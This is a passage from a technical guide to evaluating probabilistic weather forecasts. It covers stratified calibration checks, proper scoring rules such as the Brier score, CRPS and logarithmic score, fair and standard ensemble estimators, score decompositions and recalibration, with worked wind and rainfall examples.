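The practical answer is to divide the cases into groups and test each group separately, which is called stratification. Region, season and lead time are the obvious divisions. Testers can also group cases by the state of the forecast, such as its spread, the ensemble mean's distance from climate, or the large-scale flow at the start. In the worked example with member variance 1.21, the overall PIT histogram was flat, but it would slope downwards for days with a high ensemble mean and upwards for days with a low one. Grouping by spread would similarly show whether the ensemble's spread distinguishes settled days from unsettled ones.

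The grouping may use any information available when the forecaster issued the forecast, but not the outcome. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, if a tester keeps only the cases where the outcome exceeded 2, about a third of the outcomes lie above the 95% quantile of the ideal forecaster's forecasts, instead of 5%. The forecasts are perfect, but the tester has selected cases where the outcome tended to be higher than anyone could have expected. If the tester instead keeps the cases where μ exceeded 2, the ideal forecaster's PIT values are uniform. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen warn that evaluating forecasts only on observed extremes also encourages forecasters to exaggerate, because it does not penalize false alarms.

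A subtler form of selection arises when testers group a small ensemble's forecasts by their mean or spread. An unusually high mean of ten members is partly due to chance in the draws, so the outcome tends to be lower. In a perfect ten-member ensemble with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.7 between members, the outcome averages 1.92 when the ensemble mean is 2. When the members lie unusually close together, the outcome falls outside their range more often than usual. A tester could mistake either effect for miscalibration.

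One solution is to use half the members to form the groups and rank the outcome among the other half. In a perfect ensemble, the outcome and the members of the second half remain interchangeable whatever values the first half takes, so all ranks are equally likely in every group. With ten members, this leaves only six possible ranks, so the method works better for ensembles of 50 or more.

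## Scoring the whole distribution with proper scoring rules

Histograms and spread–error comparisons can show a forecaster what to fix, but they can't rank two forecasters, since the climatological forecaster passes them with very wide intervals. A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty based on the forecast distribution and the outcome, and the forecaster with the lower average penalty ranks first. However, some plausible penalties favour forecasters who understate their uncertainty.

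### Proper and improper penalties

Suppose that the outcome y comes from a distribution G and the forecaster issues a distribution F. Let S(F, y) be the penalty and S(F, G) its average over outcomes drawn from G. The scoring rule is proper if

S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for every F and G,

so that no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F = G. A forecaster who believes G then does best by issuing G. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

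The Brier score applies to a single event. If the forecast probability is p, the penalty is (p − z)², where z is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. For the 16% chance of a wind above 10 m/s at station A, the expected penalty is 0.134 for a forecaster who says 16% and 0.154 for one who says 30%.

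The error must be squared because, if the penalty were |p − z|, its expected value would be q + p(1 − 2q), which falls as p falls whenever q is below one half. A forecaster who believes the chance is 16% could then cut the expected penalty from 0.27 to 0.16 by forecasting a probability of zero.

Forecasts of a whole distribution have the same problem. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, discusses the penalty (y − μ)² + σ², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the forecast. It seems to penalise both error and vagueness. But if the outcome has mean μ_G and variance σ_G², the expected penalty is

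σ_G² + (μ_G − μ)² + σ²,

which is smallest when σ is zero. If the true standard deviation at station A is 2 m/s, an honest forecaster has an expected penalty of 4 + 4 = 8. One who claims to be certain of 8 m/s has a penalty of only 4, with intervals of zero width. Statisticians have used this penalty to choose between models, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.

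The Dawid–Sebastiani score, (y − μ)²/σ² + ln σ², is a proper alternative that is just as easy to calculate. Its expected value is smallest when both the mean and the variance are right. Lindgren tested it on 2,000 simulated outcomes whose variance changed with a known input. A model that assumed constant variance had a mean squared error of 7.39, only 6% higher than the 6.99 of a model that let the variance change. Their Dawid–Sebastiani scores differed much more clearly, at 4.82 and 1.51 respectively.

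Squared error is a proper score for the forecast mean, but it is not strictly proper because it ignores the width of the distribution.

### From the Brier score to the CRPS

A forecast distribution gives a probability for every event of the form "the wind is at or below x". The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores of all these events:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

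where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. Its properness follows from the Brier proof, with F(x) in place of p and G(x) in place of q. Integrating over all thresholds gives

expected CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx + ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx.

The first integral is zero only if F and G agree everywhere, so the CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

The second form of the CRPS uses expected differences:

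CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. In a point forecast, every draw is the same number, so the second term vanishes and the CRPS is simply the absolute error. The average CRPS of a set of point forecasts is therefore their MAE, which makes it possible to compare point and probabilistic forecasts in the units of the outcome. With distances between whole maps in place of distances between numbers, the same formula gives the energy score.

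The third form uses quantiles:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ ρ_τ(y − F⁻¹(τ)) dτ.

Here ρ_τ is the quantile loss, which penalizes each unit of error by τ when the outcome is above the forecast τ quantile and by 1 − τ when it is below. For the 95% quantile, these penalties are 0.95 and 0.05, which balance when 5% of outcomes are above the forecast, so the forecaster minimizes the expected loss by stating the true quantile. Leaving out the factor of 2 halves every score, so figures from different sources may not be directly comparable.

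For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation s, the integral has a closed form. With z = (y − μ)/s,

CRPS = s × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. At station A, z is 0.5 and the CRPS is 0.66 m/s.

If the errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average CRPS is

√(2/π) × √(σ² + s²) − s/√π.

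This is smallest when s = σ, but it rises slowly on either side. When σ = 1.5 m/s, the honest forecaster has an average CRPS of 0.846. The two miscalibrated forecasters from the earlier example, who state 1 and 2 m/s, have 0.874 and 0.866, only 3% and 2% higher. A modest gain in accuracy can easily outweigh a penalty this small.

### Interval and logarithmic scores

Some forecasters issue only an interval. Gneiting and Raftery proposed the interval score for this case. For an interval from l to u with nominal miss rate α, it is

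(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval).

The last term is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval. For a 90% interval, 2/α is 20, so missing by 1 m/s adds as much to the score as 20 m/s of extra width. Raising the upper end by a small amount d adds d to the width and reduces the penalty by 20d whenever the outcome is above the new end. These effects balance on average when the outcome has a 5% chance of being above the interval. The same holds at the lower end, so a forecaster does best by stating the true 5% and 95% quantiles.

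The logarithmic score, also called the ignorance score, is −ln f(y), where f is the forecast density. For a normal forecast it equals ½ln(2πs²) + z²/2. The score is strictly proper, and minimising it over a dataset fits a model by maximum likelihood.

The five stations have the following scores, calculated before rounding the interval limits:

| Station | Forecast mean and standard deviation (m/s) | Outcome (m/s) | Interval score, 90% (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) | Logarithmic score |
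|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 and 2 | 9 | 6.6 | 0.66 | 1.74 |
| B | 5 and 1 | 7 | 10.4 | 1.45 | 2.92 |
| C | 12 and 2.5 | 11 | 8.2 | 0.74 | 1.92 |
| D | 6 and 1.5 | 6 | 4.9 | 0.35 | 1.32 |
| E | 10 and 3 | 6 | 9.9 | 2.56 | 2.91 |
| Average | | | 8.0 | 1.15 | 2.16 |

The average CRPS of 1.15 m/s is lower than the MAE of 1.6 m/s, so the full distributions scored better than the point forecasts alone would have. Station D's point forecast was exactly right, but its CRPS is not zero because the forecast was uncertain. Station E's error was twice as large as station B's, and its CRPS is 76% higher. But E's forecast gave more probability to large errors, so the two stations' logarithmic scores are almost equal, and B has the worse interval score.

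### Two ways to score an ensemble

With an ensemble, the tester has to use a limited number of members to estimate the expected differences in the CRPS formula. Suppose the members are 1, 3 and 6 and the outcome is 4. Their distances from the outcome are 3, 1 and 2, which average 2. The differences between pairs of members are 2, 5 and 3, which sum to 20 when each pair is counted in both orders.

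The standard estimator divides this total by 2N², where N is the number of members, and the fair estimator divides it by 2N(N − 1):

- standard: 2 − 20/18 = 2 − 1.111 = 0.889
- fair: 2 − 20/12 = 2 − 1.667 = 0.333

The standard estimator includes the zero difference between each member and itself, which lowers the average difference. The fair estimator leaves those zeros out.

The standard estimator gives the exact CRPS of a forecast that assigns probability 1/3 to each of the values 1, 3 and 6. The integral form gives the same result, because the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome is 1/9 from 1 to 3, 4/9 from 3 to 4 and 1/9 from 4 to 6, which integrates to 0.889. The fair estimator treats the members as independent draws from an underlying distribution and estimates the CRPS of that distribution, which is the score the system would approach with a very large ensemble.

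The difference between the standard and fair estimators matters most when comparing ensembles of different sizes. For a perfect ensemble with normally distributed members, the standard estimator has an expected value of (σ/√π)(1 + 1/N). If σ is 2 m/s, that is 1.24 m/s with 10 members and 1.15 m/s with 50. The smaller ensemble therefore scores 8% worse, even though both draw from the correct distribution. The fair estimator's expected value is 1.13 m/s for both, so it is the right choice for comparing forecasting systems. The standard estimator is appropriate if users will receive exactly ten members and treat them as the whole forecast.

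The standard estimator also favours ensembles whose members are too close together. With ten members drawn from a normal distribution with the right mean, its expected value is lowest when that distribution's standard deviation is about 83% of the correct one. The 90% intervals of this narrower distribution would cover only 83% of outcomes. The fair estimator's expected value is lowest at the correct standard deviation.

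In a single case, the fair estimator can fail to penalize a very wide ensemble. If the outer members moved from 1 and 6 to −100 and 200, the standard score would rise from 0.889 to 33.7, but the fair score would stay at 0.333. If the members were drawn independently from such a wide distribution, the middle one would usually be far from the outcome too, so the average fair score would still be high. But the average can stay low if something adjusts the members together, keeping the middle one close to the outcome while pushing the others apart.

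### What happens when models are trained on these scores

Post-processing methods, which use past errors to correct an ensemble, often adjust its members together. Roberts (2026) examined the consequences in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, first using a simple mathematical model and then ECMWF forecasts.

In the mathematical model, the outcome is a predictable signal plus random noise. Each ensemble member is the same signal plus its own noise. When the signal and both kinds of noise have a variance of 1, the ensemble is already perfect and needs no correction. Roberts then applied a linear correction that multiplies the ensemble mean by b and each member's departure from that mean by c. The right values are b = c = 1. Roberts derived the values that minimise the expected score under each estimator:

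| Members | Estimator minimised | Spread divided by error | Variance of members divided by variance of outcomes | Expected fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | No correction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.564 |
| 3 | Standard | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.546 |
| 3 | Fair | 2.45 | 2.25 | 0.446 |
| 10 | Standard | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.562 |
| 10 | Fair | 1.24 | 1.14 | 0.556 |
| 100 | Standard | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.564 |
| 100 | Fair | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.564 |

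Both corrections make a perfect ensemble worse. Minimising the standard score makes the members vary too little from day to day, although their spread matches their error. Minimising the fair score makes the spread far too large in small ensembles. With three members, c is 2.37, so the correction more than doubles each member's distance from the mean.

The fair score nevertheless improves from 0.564 to 0.446. No forecaster who knows only the signal can have a true expected CRPS below 0.564, so the improvement can't be real. The correction makes every member depend on the same ensemble mean, so the members are no longer independent draws and the estimator is no longer fair. The distortion shrinks as the ensemble grows and is worse when the signal is weak, as in forecasts several weeks ahead.

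Roberts then trained neural networks to correct weekly average temperatures in ECMWF forecasts up to six weeks ahead, using data from 1959 to 2017. All the networks minimised the fair score, so the comparison of the two estimators comes only from the mathematical model. One design, the ensemble transformer, lets each member's correction depend on the other members. When Roberts trained it on nine members, its fair CRPS was slightly lower than that of the alternative design, but its spread was about 20% larger than its error. When he trained it on three members, the fair CRPS was much lower, but the spread grew to 2.8 times the error. The error and the spread were also both about ten times larger than in the raw forecasts.

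The nine-member version's score also overstated its quality. After Roberts removed average biases, its fair CRPS on nine-member forecasts was significantly better than that of the uncorrected forecasts in weeks two to six. On 100-member forecasts, it appeared to be worse than no correction. The 100-member result is less certain because it covers only 24 start dates, compared with 288 for the nine-member forecasts, but it agrees with the mathematics.

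The alternative, the trajectory transformer, corrects each member separately and shares information between forecast weeks instead of between members. Its spread stayed close to its error whether Roberts trained it on three or nine members and whether the forecasts had nine or 100 members. Most of its benefit came from removing average biases, and when those were excluded from the comparison, it made the first week's forecasts slightly worse. Roberts presents it as showing that the problem is avoidable, and advises checking reliability separately whenever a method adjusts members using the rest of the ensemble.

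### The choice between CRPS and logarithmic score

All strictly proper scores agree that the true distribution is best, but they can disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is better. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, compares a forecaster who overstates the standard deviation by some factor with one who understates it by the same factor. If the outcomes have a standard normal distribution and the factor is 2, the results are:

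| Stated standard deviation | Coverage of 90% intervals | Expected CRPS | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 90% | 0.564 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 0.656 | 1.74 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 0.610 | 2.23 |

The CRPS ranks the overconfident forecaster second, and the logarithmic score ranks that forecaster last. This example shows that a tester can change the winner by changing the score, so testers should choose the score before they see the results. Du warns that the example doesn't show that either score generally favors narrow or wide forecasts.

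The CRPS is practical because it is in the units of the outcome and doesn't require a density. Not needing a density is useful for rainfall, where a forecast can give a large probability to exactly zero, and for ensembles, which have no density until someone smooths them. The logarithmic score of an ensemble depends on how the tester smooths it. If the smoothed density is zero outside the range of the members, a calibrated ten-member ensemble will receive an infinite penalty in 18% of cases.

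The CRPS is also less sensitive to single cases than the logarithmic score. For a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 1, an outcome ten standard deviations from the mean has a CRPS of 9.4 and a logarithmic score of 50.9. One faulty sensor could therefore determine the result of a comparison based on the logarithmic score. Forecasters can also exploit the logarithmic score when data are recorded in steps. In a 2005 competition that Gneiting and Raftery describe, they could improve their scores by placing tall, narrow spikes of density on the exact values that could occur.

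On the other hand, the severity of the logarithmic score can be an advantage, because many users would want a heavy penalty when an event happens that was forecast to be almost impossible. The logarithmic score also weights easy and hard places more evenly. Misstating the standard deviation by a given factor adds the same amount to the expected logarithmic score everywhere, while the added CRPS is proportional to the size of the errors. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the CRPS gives too much weight to cases with more dispersed outcomes. In the table of five stations, station E accounts for 44% of the total CRPS. A scaled version of the CRPS corrects for this.

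The deeper dispute is whether a score should be local, meaning that it depends only on the density at the outcome. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that when judging a scientist's conclusions, only the probability given to a small interval around the true value should count. He proved that, under smoothness conditions, the logarithmic score is the only proper score with this property, apart from changes of scale and added terms that don't depend on the forecast. A reward equal to the density itself is also local, but it is improper. If the true distribution is standard normal, forecasting that distribution has an expected reward of 0.28. A uniform forecast between −0.5 and 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.38, even though its 90% interval covers only 35% of outcomes.

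Du objects to non-local scores because they can favour a forecast that gave the outcome less probability. For instance, suppose the forecast in the earlier storm example is an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred on 4 and 16 m/s, each with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. The median is 10 m/s, but a wind of that speed is almost impossible under this forecast.

| Outcome | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
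|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 3.12 | 1.61 |
| 10 m/s | 2.72 | 18.92 |

The CRPS is better for the outcome to which the forecast assigned almost no probability. This contradicts the common claim that the CRPS always rewards probability placed near the outcome. Du adds that when outcomes are concentrated at one value, choosing the centre of a two-peaked forecast to minimise the CRPS would put that value in the gap between the peaks.

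The CRPS is still proper. Properness concerns how different forecasts score under the same distribution of outcomes, and if the wind were always 10 m/s, a forecast of exactly 10 would have a CRPS of zero. The objection matters when every available forecast is wrong, as is usual. Gneiting and Raftery defend sensitivity to distance for such cases, since many users prefer a forecast that is nearly right. If larger errors do more harm, the CRPS reflects this better than a score that ignores how far the forecast probability was from the outcome.

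Two further properties favour the logarithmic score. First, differences in the score translate directly into density ratios, so with logarithms to base 2, an advantage of one bit means that a forecaster gave the outcomes twice the density that the rival did, as a geometric average. Second, these differences stay the same after any smooth one-to-one change of variable. The CRPS only rescales when wind speeds change from m/s to km/h, but it can reverse the ranking of two forecasts when wind speed is converted to wind power, which depends on the cube of the speed. Du gives an example in which this happens for outcomes between about 11.5 and 11.9. Anyone who uses the CRPS therefore has to decide which quantity matters to them.

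The CRPS is the more practical main score for ensembles. When forecasters issue full densities, Du recommends reporting the logarithmic score too. The case for this is strong, because disagreement between the two scores is a reason to check the tails. But no proper score can verify the tails by itself. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, for any distribution, there is another with a different kind of tail whose expected score is arbitrarily close to the first's. Weighting the score towards high thresholds focuses the comparison on extremes but does not remove this limit.

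### Coarse quantile grids and normalised scores

Many forecasters issue only a few quantiles, so testers approximate the CRPS by adding up quantile losses. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster-Aware Conformal Calibration for Spatio-Temporal Distributional Prediction*, use the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles. They weight each loss by the range of levels it represents, which is more accurate than equal weights when the levels are unevenly spaced. The weights are 0.10, 0.225, 0.25, 0.225 and 0.10, which add up to 0.90 because the calculation omits the levels below 5% and above 95%.

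For station A, this approximation gives 0.62 m/s, compared with an exact CRPS of 0.66 m/s. That 7% difference is larger than many reported improvements, so such scores are comparable only if they use the same levels and weights. More importantly, two forecasts with the same five quantiles get the same approximate score, even if only one gives a hurricane any probability. So the approximation is proper for the five quantiles but not strictly proper for the whole distribution.

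Kim and colleagues use the same grid for both methods, so their comparison is fair in this respect. Their results also show why coverage should be reported alongside the score. In one test on fine-particle pollution in the United States, the new method lowered the approximate CRPS by 6.2%, but its 90% intervals covered only 80% of outcomes.

Machine learning papers often divide the summed quantile losses by the sum of the absolute outcomes, to make the result independent of units. This works for changes such as m/s to km/h, but not when the zero point is arbitrary. If temperatures average 10 °C and the average CRPS is 1 °C, the normalised score is 0.10 in Celsius but 0.0035 in kelvin, for the same forecasts. A low score may therefore reflect large outcome values more than good forecasts.

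Normalising a score can also make it improper, because the divisor depends on the outcomes. Suppose the wind will be either 4 or 16 m/s, with equal probability, and the tester divides the CRPS by the outcome. The penalty then counts four times as much when the wind is 4 m/s, so the forecaster does best by giving 16 m/s a probability of 20% instead of 50%. Dividing by the total of a long record weakens this incentive, since one outcome barely changes the total, but dividing the scores for each short series by that series' total does not.

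Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores, which express a forecaster's average score relative to that of a reference such as climatology, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. With the Brier score, however, forecasters gain very little from dishonesty when there are many independent forecasts. It is safer to compare two forecasters by the difference between their unnormalised scores on each case, so that both are judged on the same weather. Averaging these differences by date and then estimating the standard error from blocks of time allows for the same correlations as in a coverage test.

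## What an improved score is made of

A model can get a better proper score by making smaller errors, by stating its uncertainty more accurately, or by improving one of these enough to outweigh a decline in the other. The score alone doesn't show which happened. To find out, testers can split the score into parts, or recalibrate the competing models in the same way and score them again.

### A better score with worse coverage

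Take the earlier forecaster who correctly states s = 2 m/s, then adopts a model with an RMSE of 1.5 m/s but states only s = 1 m/s. If the errors are normal, the expected scores are

CRPS = √(2(s² + σ²)/π) − s/√π

logarithmic score = ½ ln(2πs²) + σ²/(2s²).

| Forecast | σ (m/s) | s (m/s) | Coverage of 90% interval | Expected CRPS (m/s) | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 | 2 | 90% | 1.128 | 2.112 |
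| New model, as issued | 1.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.874 | 2.044 |
| New model, s refitted | 1.5 | 1.5 | 90% | 0.846 | 1.824 |

Both scores improve when the forecaster changes models, although the intervals now miss 27% of outcomes instead of 10%. With the last row, we can split each improvement into the effects of accuracy and miscalibration. Greater accuracy lowered the CRPS by 0.282 m/s, but miscalibration raised it by 0.028 m/s, cancelling about a tenth of the gain. For the logarithmic score, greater accuracy brought a gain of 0.288, and miscalibration cancelled 0.220 of it, or about three quarters.

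The CRPS could improve even with far worse intervals than these. With σ = 1.5 m/s, the forecaster could state a standard deviation s of 0.13 m/s and still have a slightly lower CRPS than with the old model, though the 90% intervals would cover only 11% of outcomes. The logarithmic score is no longer better than the old model's once s drops below about 0.95 m/s, where coverage is 70%. An improved logarithmic score is therefore stronger evidence against severe overconfidence than an improved CRPS, but coverage can still be far below 90%.

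The expected score of any forecast is the score of a forecaster who makes the same errors but states their distribution correctly, plus a penalty for misstating it. For the CRPS, the first part is σ/√π. It fell from 1.128 to 0.846, while the penalty rose from 0 to 0.028. This is consistent with properness, which guarantees only that the penalty is never negative and is zero for the true distribution, not that the better-scoring of two different models has the smaller penalty. The forecaster still has no reason to understate the uncertainty, because s = 1.5 would score better than s = 1.

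### Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score

With real forecasts nobody knows σ, so testers have to estimate the penalty from the data. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to do this for the Brier score in 1973. The tester groups the cases by forecast probability, finds how often the event occurred in each group, and replaces each forecast with that frequency. This gives three average Brier scores: B for the original forecasts, B_c for the recalibrated ones, and B_r for a constant forecast of the event's overall frequency. Then

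B = (B − B_c) − (B_r − B_c) + B_r.

The first bracket is miscalibration, the amount by which recalibration improves the score. The second is discrimination, the amount by which the recalibrated forecasts beat the constant forecast. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for every forecaster. Meteorologists often call miscalibration "reliability" and discrimination "resolution", so a small reliability term means good calibration.

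Suppose a forecaster gives strong winds a 20% chance on 50 days and a 60% chance on another 50. The winds occur on 5 of the first 50 days (10%) and 35 of the second 50 (70%). The Brier score is 0.160. Recalibrating the forecasts to 10% and 70% lowers it to 0.150, and a constant forecast of 40% would score 0.240. Miscalibration is therefore 0.010 (0.160 − 0.150), discrimination is 0.090 (0.240 − 0.150) and uncertainty is 0.240.

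The method works well when there are a few distinct probabilities and many cases of each. If every forecast probability is different, each group has one case and an observed frequency of 0 or 1, so the recalibrated forecasts are perfect and the entire Brier score counts as miscalibration. Testers usually avoid this by binning similar probabilities, but the result then depends on the choice of bins. Small bins also make calibrated forecasts look miscalibrated, because observed frequencies vary by chance. If a forecaster correctly states 10% and 70%, the expected miscalibration term is 0.003 with 50 cases in each group and 0.015 with 10.

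A later version avoids bins by using isotonic regression, the averaging method behind the potential CRPS. For example, if forecasts of 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the method averages the second and third outcomes, which are in the wrong order, and gives recalibrated probabilities of 0, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%. The Brier score falls from 0.202 to 0.100, so the miscalibration term is 0.102. Murphy's original grouping would give a miscalibration term of 0.202. With only five cases, much of the 0.102 could still be due to chance.

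### Decomposing the CRPS

Waghmare and Ziegel give a form of the decomposition that applies to any proper score. It compares each forecast with the distribution of outcomes among all cases that received the same forecast. If the winds in the example have a standard deviation of 5 m/s over the year and every distribution is normal, the uncertainty term for the CRPS is 2.821 m/s. The new model increases discrimination from 1.693 to 1.975 m/s and miscalibration from 0 to 0.028 m/s.

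The miscalibration term only compares cases with the same forecast, so it can be zero even when conditional coverage is poor. For example, the earlier climatological forecaster has zero miscalibration, but its 90% intervals cover only 63% of outcomes when the state of the atmosphere is μ = 2. Its CRPS is higher than the ideal forecaster's (0.798 compared with 0.564) entirely because it has less discrimination.

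Real forecast distributions are almost never identical, so grouping identical ones fails just as it does for distinct probabilities. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways around this.

Hans Hersbach's method, published in 2000, is for ensembles. The tester sorts the members in each case and looks at the gaps between neighbouring members:

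1. For each gap, take the stated probability of an outcome below it. In a ten-member ensemble this is 30% for the gap between the third and fourth members.
2. Estimate how often outcomes fell below the middle of that gap, giving more weight to cases where the gap was wide.
3. Square the difference between the two figures and multiply it by the gap's average width. If the frequency is 40% and the average width 0.5 m/s, the gap contributes 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005 m/s.
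4. Add up the contributions, including those from outcomes outside the range of the ensemble.

The total is the miscalibration term. It mostly measures departures from a flat rank histogram, so opposite faults can cancel. For example, the earlier ensemble whose members varied too much from day to day had a flat PIT histogram and the same spread every day. Arnold and colleagues prove that a slightly modified version of Hersbach's term is exactly zero for such forecasts. Correcting the ensemble's exaggerated departures from climate would still lower the CRPS from 0.327 to 0.320.

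Hersbach's discrimination term is whatever remains after the other terms, and it can be negative, though a negative value has no sensible interpretation. But the method is fast enough for very large datasets.

The CRPS is the sum of Brier scores over all thresholds, so another approach applies isotonic regression at each threshold and adds up the results. A similar method works with quantile losses. Both guarantee that no term is negative, but they treat each threshold or quantile separately, so they can miss faults in the distribution as a whole.

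Arnold and colleagues instead recalibrate whole distributions. One forecast is higher than another if it gives at least as much probability to exceeding every threshold. Among all sets of distributions that preserve the order of every such pair, they choose the set with the lowest average CRPS on the data. The miscalibration term is the resulting reduction in average CRPS. They prove that this term is never smaller than the terms obtained by recalibrating thresholds or quantiles separately.

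This method can mislead when few forecasts can be put in order. Suppose station A's forecast has mean 8 m/s and standard deviation 2, and station B's has mean 5 and standard deviation 1. A's forecast has the higher mean, but the two curves cross at 2 m/s because A's wider distribution gives more probability to very low winds. With too many such crossings, the method has so few constraints that it fits each outcome almost perfectly and counts nearly the whole score as miscalibration. Arnold and colleagues address this by ignoring crossings outside a range that contains all the outcomes, chosen so that the average CRPS changes by less than 0.1%. If no wind was below 3 m/s, for instance, the crossing at 2 m/s could be ignored and A's forecast ranked above B's.

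The fit also uses the same outcomes as the score, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will usually get a miscalibration term above zero. The computing time grows with the square of the number of cases. The method doesn't work for the logarithmic score, because the recalibrated distributions are discrete and have no density.

For one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts from ECMWF's 52-member ensemble at Frankfurt Airport, the average CRPS was 0.75 mm and the uncertainty term 1.21 mm. The rest depended heavily on the method:

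| Method | Miscalibration (mm) | Discrimination (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping identical forecasts | 0.75 | 1.21 |
| Isotonic, whole distributions | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Isotonic, separate quantiles | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Isotonic, separate thresholds | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Hersbach, modified | 0.08 | 0.54 |

Excluding the first row, which is meaningless, miscalibration makes up 11% to 45% of the CRPS. The highest figure may be partly due to overfitting, because ensembles often cross. A miscalibration term is therefore comparable only with terms from the same method and the same cases.

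Used that way, the decomposition can show differences that the total score does not. Arnold and colleagues compared methods for correcting these rainfall forecasts at Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich. All of them improved considerably on the raw ensemble, which discriminated very well but was poorly calibrated. Methods that assumed a fixed shape for the rainfall distribution kept more of that discrimination, while more flexible methods were better calibrated. In a separate comparison on standard machine learning datasets, Monte Carlo dropout had high discrimination but poor calibration.

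### Recalibrating both models before comparing them

A more direct check, which also avoids fitting and scoring on the same outcomes, is to give the old and new models the same recalibration:

1. Choose a period that neither model was trained on, and divide it into an earlier part for fitting and a later part for testing.
2. Recalibrate both models on the earlier part, using the same method and the same cases. The simplest method multiplies every stated standard deviation by one factor, chosen separately for each model to minimise its average CRPS.
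3. Score both models on the later part, before and after recalibration, and report coverage and interval width beside each score.

The difference between the recalibrated scores shows how much more useful information the new model provides. The change in each model's own score shows how much of its miscalibration this method could remove. The following cases use the CRPS formula for normal errors and assume that the fitted factor is exactly right:

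| Old model (σ, s) | New model (σ, s) | CRPS as issued, old → new | CRPS recalibrated, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 1.5, 1 | 1.128 → 0.874 | 1.128 → 0.846 |
| 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 1.220 → 1.128 | 1.128 → 1.128 |
| 2, 1 | 2.1, 2.1 | 1.220 → 1.185 | 1.128 → 1.185 |

In every row, the new model scores better than the old one before recalibration. In the first row, it is more accurate but has become overconfident. In the second, its only advantage is a better width, which refitting one number would also give the old model. In the third, the new model is less accurate, and the old model scores better after recalibration.

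The scores as issued matter to someone who will use the forecasts unchanged, while the recalibrated scores matter more to a weather service, which would correct either model before releasing its forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues point out that most comparisons of neural and physical weather models use the physical model's raw output, although services normally correct it first. They describe their own potential CRPS as slightly optimistic because it fits the correction to the test outcomes, and note that testers could fit it to past data instead.

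If a model's intervals are too wide in the tropics and too narrow elsewhere, a single global factor leaves both faults in place, and the model will seem less informative than it is. A separate factor for each region would correct this but needs more data. If recalibration makes the score worse in the test period, the errors have probably changed since the fitting period, or there were too few cases to fit the factor well.

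### Models with good scores and poor coverage

Manokhin's 2026 comparison, mentioned earlier for its very low coverage figures, includes six forecasting methods. DeepNPTS is a neural network that learns how to sample from past values. The older NPTS also samples past values, but it favours recent ones instead of learning how to sample. Manokhin's own method, CSP, needs no training and combines past values from the same point in the seasonal cycle with past errors of a simple seasonal forecast.

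| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average normalised quantile loss | CRPS relative to the median method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNPTS | 66% | 0.388 | 1.26 |
| CSP (adaptive version) | 89% | 0.405 | 0.92 |
| NPTS | 95% | 0.438 | 1.43 |

DeepNPTS had the lowest average quantile loss of the six methods but also the lowest coverage, while NPTS had exactly the right average coverage but the worst relative CRPS. Choosing a method by quantile loss or coverage alone would have meant overlooking a serious weakness.

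The choice of quantiles explains part of the conflict. Manokhin averaged the loss over levels from 10% to 90%, which leaves out the limits of a 95% interval, the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. On the CRPS, which includes the tails, DeepNPTS does much worse than CSP. Averaging over windows also matters. CSP had a worse average quantile loss than DeepNPTS, but when Manokhin compared the two methods window by window, CSP had the better loss significantly more often.

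The comparison needs some caution because Manokhin is proposing a rival to DeepNPTS and did not tune DeepNPTS for each dataset. It used ten series from each of six datasets, and its significance tests treat the 380 forecast windows as independent, although many come from the same series. Better tuning might improve the 66% coverage, but the result still shows that a model can have a competitive quantile loss and very poor intervals.

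Rühling Cachay and colleagues tested their own model, U-Cast, by keeping the network from the first stage of training and repeating only the CRPS fine-tuning. In the experiment mentioned earlier, where the spread improved but the CRPS got worse, they replaced dropout with a vector of 32 random numbers that rescales and shifts the network's internal signals. They also tried dropout rates of 5% and 15% instead of the standard 10%. Both rates gave a CRPS within 1% of the standard version's, but the 5% rate had the best ratio of spread to error.

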